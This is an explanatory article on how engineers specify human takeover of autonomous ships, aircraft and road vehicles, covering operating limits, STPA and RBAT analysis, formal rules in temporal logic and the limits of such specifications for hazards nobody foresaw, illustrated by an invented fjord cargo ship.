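# Specifying human–machine interaction and operator takeover for autonomous ships, aircraft and road vehicles in unanticipated situations

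## Autonomous vehicles and the people who take over from them

An autonomous vehicle is a ship, aircraft or road vehicle that can navigate for at least part of a journey without a person at the controls. Very few such vehicles operate entirely without people. Designers give the vehicle a way to call a human when it meets something it cannot handle, and they give the human, who may be many kilometres away, a way to intervene. A takeover is any transfer of control from the vehicle to a human. Engineers have to decide who will take over, how quickly, with what information and with what powers, long before anyone can say what will trigger the takeover.

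In an invented example, a small battery-powered ship carries containers across a fjord with nobody aboard. Ashore, one remote operator, a qualified person who can supervise, advise or control a vehicle from outside it, watches this ship and two others. The ship's radar and cameras detect two workboats lying almost still, a mile and a half ahead and some way apart. The boats are holding the remains of a fish-farm ring that a storm tore loose overnight, and its net hangs between them just below the surface, where the sensors cannot detect it. The collision-avoidance software treats the gap as open water and plots a course through it. Nobody on the design team listed a drifting fish pen among the things the ship might meet. The operator gets an alert, but it reports only low confidence in the classification of one of the boats. At ten knots, the ship will reach the net in about nine minutes.

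Marit, an all-electric cargo ship meant to cross the Oslofjord without crew, still had two people aboard in July 2026, pending final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. They can take control if needed. The industry has also shifted its attention from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones, according to Kei (2026) in *MASS Momentum*. Kei works at ABS, a society that sets technical standards for ships.

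### Why designers keep a human

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, likens it to a person directing a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and contingencies. The machine carries out the task using its own sensors and limited intelligence, reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Many machines can be supervised from one station.

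Sheridan was writing about robots in space, where there are clear reasons to split the work this way. Signal delay makes it hard for a distant person to steer by hand, and even without delay, a machine on the spot can react faster to an impending collision. But many of the tasks are unpredictable or come up only once, so nobody can program a machine for all of them.

*Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) bases an account of the industrial plant operator's job on that last observation. It counts the designer as a third member of the control team, because the designer's decisions continue to have effect through the automatic system and the operators' training. Since the designer cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, someone on site has to be able to take over competently, and that person's work is "a completion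 of the system design" for the situation at hand. In the fjord, the designers did not specify how the ship should behave near a drifting fish pen, so the operator has nine minutes to work that out.

Operators need some knowledge of a design to finish it for someone else. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that operators usually learn a lot about how their equipment works but very little about why the designers chose it, and that they need those reasons when deciding whether to overrule a safety interlock. Suppliers often cannot explain the reasons later, because the person who knew them has moved to another job.

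Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, is more pessimistic about the same division of labour. Designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to eliminate the job still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. Written procedures do not solve this because they cannot cover every possibility, and Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

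In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warn safety analysts against offering "the operator will prevent that" as the solution to every hazard. They recommend that engineers first analyse the vehicle without any operator whose only purpose is safety, then add a human where the analysis shows a need. If the human is there as a safety function, someone has to argue that the function will work when needed. Transferring control can also create dangers. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, identifies the transfer as a particular concern for engineers looking for hazards.

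Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues reviewed experience at sea, in the air, on rail and on the road in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*. They found projects that did not consider the human operator until late, then treated the operator as a back-up who would adapt to whatever the technology could not do. One case is AutoFerry, a Norwegian passenger ferry project. A small-scale version had run into the harbour after its positioning system dropped out. At the start of 2021, the project still had no established plan for who should operate the ferry or how they would intervene in an emergency.

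In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization's safety committee adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code bases its division of work between people and automation on the premise that operation without any human interaction has limitations. Crew and remote operators should therefore always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should have "ample time" and sufficient information to do so. These conditions are hard to guarantee for events that nobody has anticipated.

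### Kinds of takeover and of remote operation

The alert in the fjord begins a machine-initiated takeover, in which the system alerts a human to take control. If the software had instead classified both workboats with high confidence, it would have sent no alert. The ship would then have stayed out of the net only if the operator happened to look at the camera picture, recognised the floats of a fish pen and stepped in, which would have been an operator-initiated takeover. Some studies call the first kind a "handover" and use "takeover" only for the second, so comparing their results requires checking how each study uses the terms. An override is the operator's act of taking a function away from the automation. An operator can override the speed, for example, and leave the steering alone.

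Neither unaided monitoring nor an alert is dependable. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alert helps, but people can dismiss it.

In *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) asked eight operators from two Swedish transport agencies to think aloud while using an adapted traffic-monitoring system to follow simulated autonomous ships that ran into trouble. The ten scenarios involved component failures, unexpected surroundings or both, and each participant faced three to five of them in a three-hour session. Several participants said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship must be able to cope, and then did not investigate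 a clear warning about such a meeting. One missed the changes in the sensor data and realised only from the camera picture that a boat without AIS, the radio system by which vessels broadcast their identity and position, had come close. A study of eight people using a mock-up cannot establish how often this would happen at sea, but it does show that a competent operator can receive an alert and still not take over.

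An operator can respond in more than one way. The MASS Code uses one broad term, remote operation, for operating a ship's functions from outside the ship, but the differences between the kinds of operation it covers matter a good deal for design.

Remote control means directly controlling steering and speed from a distance. Shore crews already run vessels with no one aboard. OE Digital's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* reports that in October 2025 the Norwegian authorities permitted Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed vessel for subsea work, to operate entirely remotely and without a support vessel.

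In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or permission while the vehicle continues to control its own motion. One of the Swedish participants, shown a group of kayaks that the ship had flagged, thought the sensors would manage but that one kayaker might hesitate and turn back. The participant wanted to "help out a bit" by passing that on. Asplund and Ulfvengren see a reason to encourage this, because operators may be better than designers at seeing risk and may therefore take control when the risk is still quite low. Letting operators send cues that the ship can act on could avoid that. In another scenario, where a ship was approaching an area with divers, the participant wanted to slow it at once and thought a traffic operator should be able to drop its anchor if there was no time to call anyone.

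Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian shore centre began a trial of passive supervision in February 2026, in which one operator watches three vessels without intervening. The centre had received approval for one vessel in July 2025 and for two that October. Bridge crews were still aboard. Krogness describes how developers hope to extend this, with screens that show only the most critical information while all is well and switch to a full view when a ship needs help. If several ships ran into trouble at once, another shore crew would take responsibility.

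For the fish pen, an operator giving assistance would mark the water between the workboats as closed and let the ship find another way round. That works only if the designers gave the operator a way to mark water as closed. Assistance relies on a set of instructions defined in advance, and a strange enough event may need one that isn't in the set. Remote control doesn't have this limit, but it needs a working data link and an operator who can handle the ship.

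### Known hazards, known gaps and unknown unknowns

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, and within what limits, precise enough that someone can check the finished system against it. For a takeover, much of it consists of interaction constraints, which are rules fixed at design time on what the machine or the operator may, must or must not do towards the other. For the example ship, one constraint might be that the automation keeps steering until the remote operator has confirmed taking the helm. Asplund and Ulfvengren explain that engineers have come to favour constraints because a complex system has too many possible interactions to anticipate and guard against individually. Engineers instead limit the interactions, then write requirements that specify how each component helps to enforce the limits.

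The helm rule is useful in unexpected situations because it doesn't depend on specific hazards such as kayaks, fog or nets. Other rules are designed around the trouble their designers expected. Suppose the designers also made the automation refuse any order that would bring the ship within a hundred metres of another vessel. On most days that protects everyone. But in the fjord, the only clear water may lie fifty metres from one of the workboats, and the automation would then refuse the order from the person trying to save the ship.

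How far such a rule can go wrong depends on what the designers knew. The MASS Code defines a hazard as a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. Kayaks are a known hazard for the example ship because the designers listed them and designed the ship to give them a wide berth at reduced speed. A small wooden boat without AIS in heavy rain is a known gap. The designers know that the sensors may miss it, but they have no fix. They can instead exclude heavy rain from the operational envelope (the limits of the whole operation, including who does what) and have the ship respond to it by calling the operator or entering a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position. The fish pen is an unknown unknown, a hazard the designers never identified.

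A familiar hazard can also have an effect that the designers missed. For example, they might list kayaks as a hazard but not foresee that the ship's own change of course could frighten the kayakers into turning back across its bow.

Older work on power plants makes the same division. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by how new they are, first to operators and then to designers. The three types are routine events, rare events that designers anticipated and supplied with a procedure or an automatic response, and rare events that designers did not anticipate, in which the operator must improvise. Even diligent designers cannot eliminate the third type, because they never work from a complete list of events. As the task force on the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had pointed out, they work from representative classes of scenario that they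 judge likely and severe enough to consider.

Vicente and Rasmussen go further and call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They draw on earlier reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which the damaging errors arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, anticipated. Such reviews are good evidence that failures are concentrated in situations the design does not cover, but they cannot show how often improvisation succeeds because they leave out surprises that operators handled without an accident.

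Asplund and Ulfvengren argue that a ship that cannot even bring itself to a safe state has, by definition, met something its engineers did not envision or whose full implications they misunderstood. This is a little too simple, because a design team can foresee a double engine failure in a narrow channel, judge it too improbable to pay for, and knowingly leave it to the operator. "Unknown" also means unknown to the people who wrote the specification, while anyone who works on that fjord may have seen a fish pen break loose.

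### Time and room at sea, on the road and in the air

The longer a vehicle stays safe without help, the more its operator can improvise. Bainbridge gives a rough scale. If a process can keep running for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it will fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. For failures between these extremes, highly practised manual reactions can gain some time.

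A ship in open water is one of the easier cases for takeover, because the operator often has minutes to respond and the ship can slow down, turn away or anchor. But Bainbridge also notes that plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Nine minutes seems short by comparison, and a ship near a quay or in a narrow channel has far less time.

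A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. Hoem and colleagues list the need for rapid human response as one of the new risks of vehicle automation, especially in partly automated cars that rely on a driver. However, a car can usually stop. Many of the small autonomous shuttle buses in their review travel at 12 to 30 kilometres an hour, cannot steer round an obstacle, and wait until it has gone. Stopping still carries risks. The shuttle projects listed falls among passengers during abrupt stops as a main risk, and of the 21 accidents reported for Google-Waymo cars in 2017, 19 were rear-end collisions at junctions with traffic lights, where human drivers had misread what the automated car would do.

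An aircraft in the air has no such option, and Bainbridge uses it as an example of a process that somebody or something must stabilise because nobody can shut it down. Height may give the crew or the remote pilot some time, and a small drone may be able to hover or land, but every flight has to end in some kind of landing. Hoem and colleagues cite a 2013 study of large American drones that found 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for aircraft with a pilot aboard. Immature technology accounts for part of that gap, but the leading causes stemmed from poor attention to human factors, including badly designed ground-station controls.

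Although the designers of the example ship could not have anticipated the drifting fish pen, they could have specified whom the ship would alert, how long it would hold off while waiting for an answer, and whether the operator's order to stop would override the software's plan to continue. Designers of ships, cars and aircraft all need to determine which parts of a takeover they can specify in advance without knowing its cause.

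## Setting operating limits and deriving the rules of interaction

Designers can specify much of a takeover without knowing what will cause it, but they need to know where the automation stops being reliable, because the operator's role begins there. They usually describe the whole operation first, then set limits for each function, then combine these into joint limits for the ship and its operators.

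### Writing down the limits

The concept of operations describes how the vehicle, its automation and its operators will work together. The International Maritime Organization makes it the base document for approving an autonomous ship, and its MASS Code includes a template. The template covers the ship's purpose, physical characteristics (including manoeuvrability and stored energy), modes of operation, limits and fallback states, as well as the control centre ashore and the tasks of the people involved. For the container ship in the fjord, the core of the document would be that the ship runs between two quays with nobody aboard. The software steers in open water, the remote operator steers at the quays, and one operator watches three ships.

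Engineers then write an operational design domain (ODD) for each function, which sets out the conditions it is designed to work in. Under the MASS Code, an ODD covers internal conditions, such as a failed component, as well as weather and geography. It should be based on a risk assessment and state how much human interaction the function needs, and the system should be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD. Suppose the example ship's object detection needs a mile of visibility and two working cameras, its collision avoidance can handle up to eight vessels within six nautical miles, and the ship can hold position in winds of up to 12 metres per second.

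How far people can trust a piece of equipment depends on the conditions and other equipment around it. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) gives the example of a ship's autopilot, which does the same thing in three different situations. With no obstacles ahead, the crew can leave it alone. Among obstacles, an officer has to keep judging whether to step in. If engineers connect the autopilot to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm early enough, the crew can leave it alone even among obstacles until the alarm sounds.

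The operational envelope covers the whole operation, including the people in it, and can be wider than the overlap of the operational design domains (ODDs) of the functions the ship depends on. If one camera fails, for example, object detection is outside its ODD, but the ship may be able to continue at six knots with the operator checking the remaining images. The envelope can include such a situation as long as it names the person who compensates for the function's limits. Lloyd's Register, in research written in consultation with the University of Warwick, likewise treats the envelope as an extension of the ODD that adds system configurations, transitions between states and the allocation of tasks between people and automation.

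### Why the operator belongs inside the envelope

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry, and it leaves out the human's responsibilities. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, link this omission to the industry's aim of driving with no human in the loop. They expect ships to keep sharing control with humans. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that a staffed control centre is worth paying for, and an operator there usually has time to act. Software also cannot reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated encounter, although it can model wind and rocks.

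Leaving the operator out of the ODD creates a practical problem because, as Rødseth and Wennersberg point out, a car needs its driver immediately when it leaves its ODD. To give a human time to respond, the automation has to stay within a smaller region of the ODD where it can predict problems early enough to call someone. In that region, the response deadline (T_DL, how long the automation can keep the situation safe alone) is longer than the maximum response time (T_MR, the longest an operator needs to get ready). Elsewhere in the envelope, the operator has to be attentive or in control. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore treat a takeover within the envelope as a planned part of the operation, not as a fallback.

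Rødseth and colleagues write an envelope by generalising from a real voyage. Their example, a round trip between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway, has twenty legs and port operations, ten each way, which they reduce to six use cases. Each use case is a type of operation, such as transit in sheltered water, with permitted ranges for variables like traffic density, wave height and depth under the keel. The use cases don't name places, so an owner who wants to move the ship to another fjord would, in principle, only have to show that each new use case lies inside an old one. However, five of the six sets of approval guidelines they reviewed required the geographic area in the approval documents.

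In their notation, the envelope's state space O is the union of the use cases, U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U₆. For each function j, designers divide O into regions Mⱼₖ and mark who is responsible for the function in each region. The division has to meet two conditions:

- Mⱼₖ ∩ Mⱼₗ = ∅ whenever k ≠ l, so that no state gives one function two conflicting assignments.
- For every state c in O and every function j, some region Mⱼₖ contains c, so that no state leaves a function unassigned.

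The example needs eight regions for three functions: energy production, cargo handling and navigation. A single region covers energy production in all six use cases, but the operator takes over navigation in port and in dense traffic.

These conditions can reveal a forgotten combination of listed variables, but not a variable that nobody listed. The fjord ship's state space has no variable for nets between workboats, so the state "two stationary vessels, good visibility, light traffic" is unambiguously assigned to the automation. In 2021 Rødseth and colleagues described the completeness of the envelope as still under research.

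Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, allow more for unexpected situations. They pair each state with the events that could occur in it, and they include a region where the automation may operate alone but needs a human if it fails to find a safe solution. This region is meant for systems based on artificial intelligence, whose designers may not know whether every case has a workable solution. But the automation still has to detect that it has no solution. In the fjord example it has found one, the gap between the boats, so this condition would not bring in a human.

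### From normal operation to the unsafe state

The MASS Code defines nested states based on these limits. Operation is normal while the ship is inside its envelope and its functions are inside their ODDs. If salt spray blinds one camera on the fjord ship, object detection leaves its ODD. The ship then slows to six knots and the operator starts checking the picture. These measures keep the ship inside its envelope, but its state is now degraded.

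Heavy rain lies outside the envelope, so it should instead send the ship into a fallback state, in this case stopping and holding position. Designers must define in advance, in testable terms, how the ship enters the state and recovers from it. The state must not create an intolerable risk. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that this is a lower standard than "minimal risk condition" suggests, since a fallback state need not be the safest one possible. Holding position suits a quiet stretch of fjord but not the middle of a ferry route, so a ship may need several fallback states.

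If the wind then rises above 12 metres per second, the ship can no longer hold its position. It has gone beyond its fallback state, and the Code calls for a contingency plan, such as anchoring and requesting a tug.

Suppose the rain starts and the thrusters do not respond to the command to hold position. The ship continues at ten knots, outside its envelope and in a state that nobody planned. The MASS Code calls this an unsafe state, a term that also covers a system exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. The Code lists a ship's inability to enter a fallback state among the events that should raise an alert.

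The fish pen fits this scheme badly. Apart from low confidence in one classification, every variable the ship monitors is within limits, so its status is normal. The ship is arguably already in an unsafe state because its sensors cannot handle a hidden net, but nothing it measures would trigger the change of status. The nested states specify what should happen after the ship detects that it has crossed a limit, but it may never detect this if the hazard is unlisted.

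### Deriving interaction constraints with STPA

Operating limits specify when control should pass to the operator, but not how the transfer could go wrong. Engineers can investigate that with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding how unsafe interactions could cause accidents, even when every part works as designed. They first define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they receive. They then look for commands that could be unsafe and work out how each might come about. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends starting with a rough control structure before the details are settled, so that the results can shape the design.

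The running example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller creates a hazard if it fails to brake on landing, brakes during a normal take-off, brakes too late after touchdown, or stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Each entry includes the context that makes it hazardous, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe.

The same questions apply to the action "request takeover", although it is debatable whether this is a control action. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for purposeful decisions that serve a goal and usually carry authority. A pilot who declares an emergency, for example, gets a response from air traffic control without controlling it. By that definition, the ship's request is feedback to the operator. Leveson and Thomas add that mislabelling feedback as a control action seldom affects the results, because the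 next step of the analysis also examines missing and delayed feedback.

For the fjord ship, the relevant hazards are coming too close to an obstacle and having either no controller or two competing ones. The table turns each unsafe request into an interaction constraint. It treats the request as a signal that stays on until something ends it, because only a lasting signal can end too soon.

| How the request goes wrong | What happens in the fjord | Rule |
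|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software finds no route that meets its safety margins, but carries on without calling | The software must request a takeover when it finds no such route, or when a function it needs is about to leave its ODD |
| Given wrongly | The software calls an operator who is already steering another ship | The software must call a free operator or, if there is none, put the ship in a fallback state |
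| Given too early | The boats are not yet visible on camera, so the operator sees nothing wrong and declines | The software must repeat the request if the cause persists as the ship gets closer |
| Given too late | The ship is one minute from the boats and the operator needs three | The software must send the request while the response deadline is still longer than the maximum response time |
| Ended too soon | The software cancels the request while the operator is taking the helm, and neither is clearly in charge | The request must stay open until the operator takes control or expressly declines, and the automation must steer until the operator takes control |

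The rule against missing requests has a weakness that becomes clear when engineers ask how each unsafe action could happen. If the software had classified both boats with confidence, its route through the gap would have met its margins, and it would have complied with the rule without calling anyone. Rewording the rule does not help while its trigger depends on the software's own assessment of the danger. Engineers could add a cruder trigger, such as a request before the ship passes between any two stationary vessels less than half a mile apart. That would cover a fish pen, a towline or a stretched cable without anyone having to list these hazards, but it would also cause many needless calls near moorings.

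*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) reports 31 unsafe control actions for ships in a degraded state, and 92 scenarios in which those actions lead to losses. According to the study, STPA can still miss unknown unknowns, because it relies on control structures, hazards and losses that the analysts defined beforehand.

### What RBAT adds

STPA applies to any kind of system. DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, developed RBAT (Risk-Based Assessment Tool) specifically for autonomous and remotely operated ships, under contract to the European Maritime Safety Agency. The MASS Code refers designers to both methods.

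*RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) sets out the method in 19 steps. Analysts break the ship's mission into phases, operations, functions and finally actions, each performed by a single human or software agent. They then apply a list of guidewords to each action. Most resemble the STPA questions, but RBAT adds "not followed/rejected", for a command that the receiver ignores although it is working as intended. Applying that guideword to a takeover request leads analysts directly to the case of an operator who sees the alert and does nothing, as some of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants did. In STPA, analysts would reach this problem later, when they look for causes.

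RBAT also requires analysts to identify what would stop an unsafe condition from becoming an accident. In one example, several measures protect a ship against grounding. The ship has an automatic avoidance system, an operator can act on the camera and radar pictures, and the electronic chart raises a separate alarm. If the operator does not react to that alarm within a set time, the navigation software holds the ship in position. Each measure must deal with the original problem on the assumption that the earlier ones had no effect.

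A time limit like this would help in the fjord, because the ship would stop when the time ran out, whether or not anyone knew about the net. But the countdown starts only when there is an alert, and on a badly designed console an operator could stop the countdown just by acknowledging the alert.

STPA produces constraints without ranking them. Kvinnesland and colleagues rank each scenario by the severity of its worst outcome, the ship's exposure to the conditions that make it possible, and the strength of the measures against it. They use no failure probabilities, because faults in software and specifications are often present from the first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances occur. In a harbour with a five-knot limit, the remaining risk can be higher for a collision with a kayak than with another ship, even though the ship meets kayaks less often. The limit makes a collision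 with another ship much less severe, but a kayaker may die even at that speed, and the kayak may not show on radar.

This helps designers decide which known danger to work on first, but is less useful for finding new ones. The method includes unfamiliar objects among the things a function may be unable to handle, so a conscientious team would at least discuss them. The team would still have to think of a net before it could judge how much harm one could do.

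### Making the rules checkable

Rules written in ordinary language can have gaps and contradictions that are easy to miss. Engineers can expose some of them with a state machine, a diagram of the modes a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Rødseth and colleagues give one with four states for a ship's automatic controller. In the idle state, the controller waits for the operator to transfer control to it. In the automatic navigation state, it controls the ship and sends the operator a request to intervene if traffic becomes too dense. It then enters a transfer state, in which it keeps steering while it waits for the operator to respond. If the response deadline expires, the ship enters a minimum risk condition, for example by stopping and holding position, until the operator takes control.

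Specifications can easily omit what happens when a takeover request goes unanswered. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite Inagaki and Sheridan, who criticised the car industry's definition of conditional automation and wanted it to state explicitly that the vehicle goes to a minimum risk condition if the user does not respond in time.

Engineers can then write the rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". The formula p W q means that p stays true until q happens, or forever if q never does. Let "auto" mean that the automation commands the rudder and propeller, and "remote" that the operator does. Three of the rules for the fjord ship become:

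- G (auto ↔ ¬remote): exactly one of them is in control at every moment.
- G (request → (auto W confirm)): after a request, the automation steers until the operator confirms taking control.
- G (request → F (confirm ∨ fallback)): every request ends with the operator in control or the ship in a fallback state.

The rule about how requests end is stricter than the table because it does not let an operator simply decline. It also sets no time limit, but in a timed logic engineers can replace F with "within d seconds" and make d no longer than the response deadline.

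Writing rules in this form makes conflicts between them easy to see. Suppose again that the automation refuses any order that would bring the ship within a hundred metres of another vessel. The MASS Code expects the means of override to be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate in effect. If "order" stands for a steering order from an operator who has overridden the automation, and "near" means that obeying it would bring the ship within a hundred metres of another vessel, then the override requirement is G (order → obey) and the hundred-metre rule is G ((order ∧ near) → ¬obey). No design can satisfy both once an operator orders the ship that close to a workboat. The designers have to resolve the conflict in advance, or the operator will learn which rule takes precedence only while operating the ship. They might apply the hundred-metre rule only to the software's own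 plans.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. It either confirms that a property holds or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. Engineers can use one to look for mode confusion, in which the operator misunderstands what the automation is doing. They model the operator's understanding as a second state machine, driven by what the operator sees and presses, and run it together with the model of the automation. One property to check is that the operator is steering whenever they believe they are.

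Suppose the fjord ship's console has an "acknowledge" button. The designers meant it as "seen, carry on", but an operator could take it to mean "I have control". The model checker would return a short sequence in which the ship sends a request, the operator presses the button, and the software cancels the request and resumes automatic navigation. The operator now thinks the ship is waiting for orders and turns to the chart. This also breaks the rule about how requests end, because the operator has not confirmed control and the ship is not in a fallback state. The designers could fix it by providing separate buttons for silencing the alarm and taking control.

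With four control states, three possible beliefs about who is steering, and a data link that is either up or down, this model has at most 24 combinations. An engineer could check these by hand, but three such ships together have up to 13,824 combinations, which require a program to check. The program will find only confusions that the second state machine allows for, so the system can still surprise an operator who has a misunderstanding that nobody modelled.

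### Building a controller that calls a human

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2014) uses an algorithm to construct a controller from a specification in temporal logic, whereas model checking requires an existing design. The paper applies this method to driver assistance in cars. The algorithm treats driving as a game against an environment that may make any move the specification allows. If the car can meet its specification against all such moves, it needs no human. If not, the algorithm finds how the environment could force a failure and uses this to determine when the car should ask the driver to take over.

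They set four criteria for such a controller:

- **Monitoring:** it can determine from what it observes whether it needs a human.
- **Minimal intervention:** it calls the human only when necessary.
- **Prescience:** it calls early enough for the human to respond.
- **Conditional correctness:** it meets its specification up to the point where it needs the human.

To meet these requirements, the algorithm builds a graph of the ways the environment can force a failure. It then looks for the set of steps with the lowest total weight that, when cut, leaves no path to failure. The cuts must lie far enough ahead to give the driver time to respond. Each cut becomes an assumption of the form G (a → ¬X b), where X means "at the next step". It means that whenever the situation is a, the environment will not do b next. The car drives itself while these assumptions hold and calls the driver when one fails.

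Minimal intervention and prescience conflict. The earlier a controller calls the operator, the less certain its prediction is and the more often the call is unnecessary. Minimal intervention also depends on the model of the environment. If the model omits hidden nets, passing between two stationary workboats never leads to failure in that model, so a controller that satisfied all four criteria would not call the operator.

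### What the proof assumes

A proof about a takeover has the form (E ∧ H) → S, where E is the assumptions about the environment, H is the assumptions about the human, and S is the safety property. For the fjord ship, E might include the assumption that every object able to damage the ship shows on at least one sensor, and H might include the assumption that the operator responds within three minutes and reads the mode display correctly. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if E or H is false, the proof is still valid but doesn't establish that the ship is safe.

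Engineers can use the same form to divide a large proof into smaller ones, a method called assume–guarantee reasoning. The control centre might guarantee an answer within three minutes, provided that the operator is not already steering another ship. Engineers assume that answer in the ship's proof, and the ship guarantees in return that its automation will keep the situation safe for four minutes. One party's guarantee covers another party's assumption, and any assumption that nobody guarantees remains a condition of the whole proof. If the ship's and the operator's guarantees depend on each other, the argument is circular, and the engineers also have to show that neither can be the first to fail.

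Kvinnesland and colleagues treat every assumption in an RBAT analysis as a safety requirement, because a false one may undermine the protective measures that depend on it. This works well when somebody can take responsibility for the assumption, as a control centre can for its staffing. But nobody can guarantee that sensors will detect every dangerous object in a fjord, and the drifting net makes that assumption false. If the software classifies both workboats with confidence, the ship can run into the net even while satisfying every formula, with one controller at every moment and no request outstanding.

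## How far a specification can cover what nobody foresaw

Once engineers know about the drifting net, they can correct the false assumption in their proof, but the next unforeseen event may violate a different assumption. Asplund and Ulfvengren therefore argue that assuring a safe, human-centred design "becomes impossible" for situations that neither engineers nor operators anticipated. Interaction constraints, including those engineers derive with STPA, would then fail when the operator needs them most.

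### The impossibility argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A ship that cannot bring itself to a safe state in an emergency is in a situation that its engineers did not envisage, or whose implications they misunderstood.
2. The operator who takes over is therefore dealing with an unknown unknown.
3. For an unknown unknown, engineers cannot define constraints that guarantee a suitable interaction between operator and machine.

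Engineers write constraints with certain situations in mind, and outside those situations a sensible constraint can work against the operator, as the hundred-metre rule does in the fjord. Asplund and Ulfvengren sometimes state this conclusion more cautiously. When they discuss their interviews with operators, they write only that such constraints "could be compromised". This weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it allows that a specification can still be useful.

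Engineers sometimes foresee a situation that a ship cannot handle alone, such as the double engine failure in a narrow channel. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers sometimes save time and money by not dealing with certain unlikely events, and rely on other help, such as people nearby. Designers can still prepare the operator for an engine failure with a procedure for dropping the anchor and calling a tug, an alert that names the failure, and some practice in a simulator. Constraints written specifically for engine failure would work well.

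Asplund and Ulfvengren allow for hazards that engineers knew about but did not fully understand, and an airliner crash near Amsterdam in 2009 fits that description. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a Boeing 737 approached the runway with a failed radar altimeter on the captain's side. The crew knew about the failure, and the first officer's instruments had a working altimeter. But the faulty altimeter also fed the automatic throttle, which reduced thrust too far. The throttle display used the same indication for what the crew expected and for what was actually happening. The aircraft stalled, and the crew could not recover. Boeing had recommended against using the associated autopilot or automatic throttle for an approach with this fault, but did not consider the fault a safety hazard and added no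 alerts or training for it.

A vehicle can also encounter an unknown unknown while it is still able to reach a safe state. The fjord ship could stop at any point in its nine minutes, but nothing prompts it to. Asplund and Ulfvengren acknowledge that a ship may have an accident without signalling an emergency because it has not detected that it has left its design envelope, but they leave this problem outside their study. It is arguably worse than the one they examine, because the machine never initiates a takeover.

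These objections show that being unable to reach a safe state is not the same as facing an unknown unknown. They do not refute the conclusion about constraints, since some takeovers will involve things nobody thought of. But "guarantee a suitable interaction" can mean guaranteeing that the interaction is suitable overall or only that it meets specified constraints. An interaction can satisfy every constraint and still be unsuitable, because the operator may take the helm promptly, with full authority, and steer straight into the net. Even so, engineers may be able to guarantee some constraints in an unforeseen situation.

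Suppose a switch in the control centre disconnects the collision-avoidance software from the rudder, through equipment that does not depend on that software. The switch will work whether the ship meets a net, a whale or a capsized barge, as long as the equipment it needs is intact. It would fail if lightning destroyed the ship's radio. But engineers can list the parts of their own override circuit far more completely than the objects a ship might meet in a fjord.

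### Constraining the response

The systems approach to safety associated with Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, deals with unforeseen situations mainly by limiting interactions instead of listing causes. Engineers who use this approach still need to check whether the constraints themselves cause harm, which Asplund and Ulfvengren include among the basic duties of safety engineering.

A collision between two aircraft over Überlingen in 2002 shows why rules about authority have to be clear. Feary and Roth report that an automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew an instruction and an air traffic controller almost immediately gave a different one. The written procedures were ambiguous, the crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Designers can write a rule about which instruction takes precedence without knowing how aircraft will come to be on a collision course.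 Yet studies ten years later found that crews might still follow a controller over the automatic system, and that in some cases they were right to, so settling authority in advance does not ensure that whoever holds it will be right.

Marron and colleagues extend this approach to the machine's own behaviour. They propose rules with abstract triggers, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify which sensor readings count as not understanding and what slowing down involves. The same rule might make a car on a motorway reduce speed and a delivery robot in a factory yard stop at once.

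If low confidence in a classification counted as not understanding, the fjord ship would slow from ten knots to five when it sent its alert. The operator would have about 18 minutes instead of nine before the ship reached the net, even though nobody had written a rule about nets. But if the ship classified both boats confidently, it would keep its speed.

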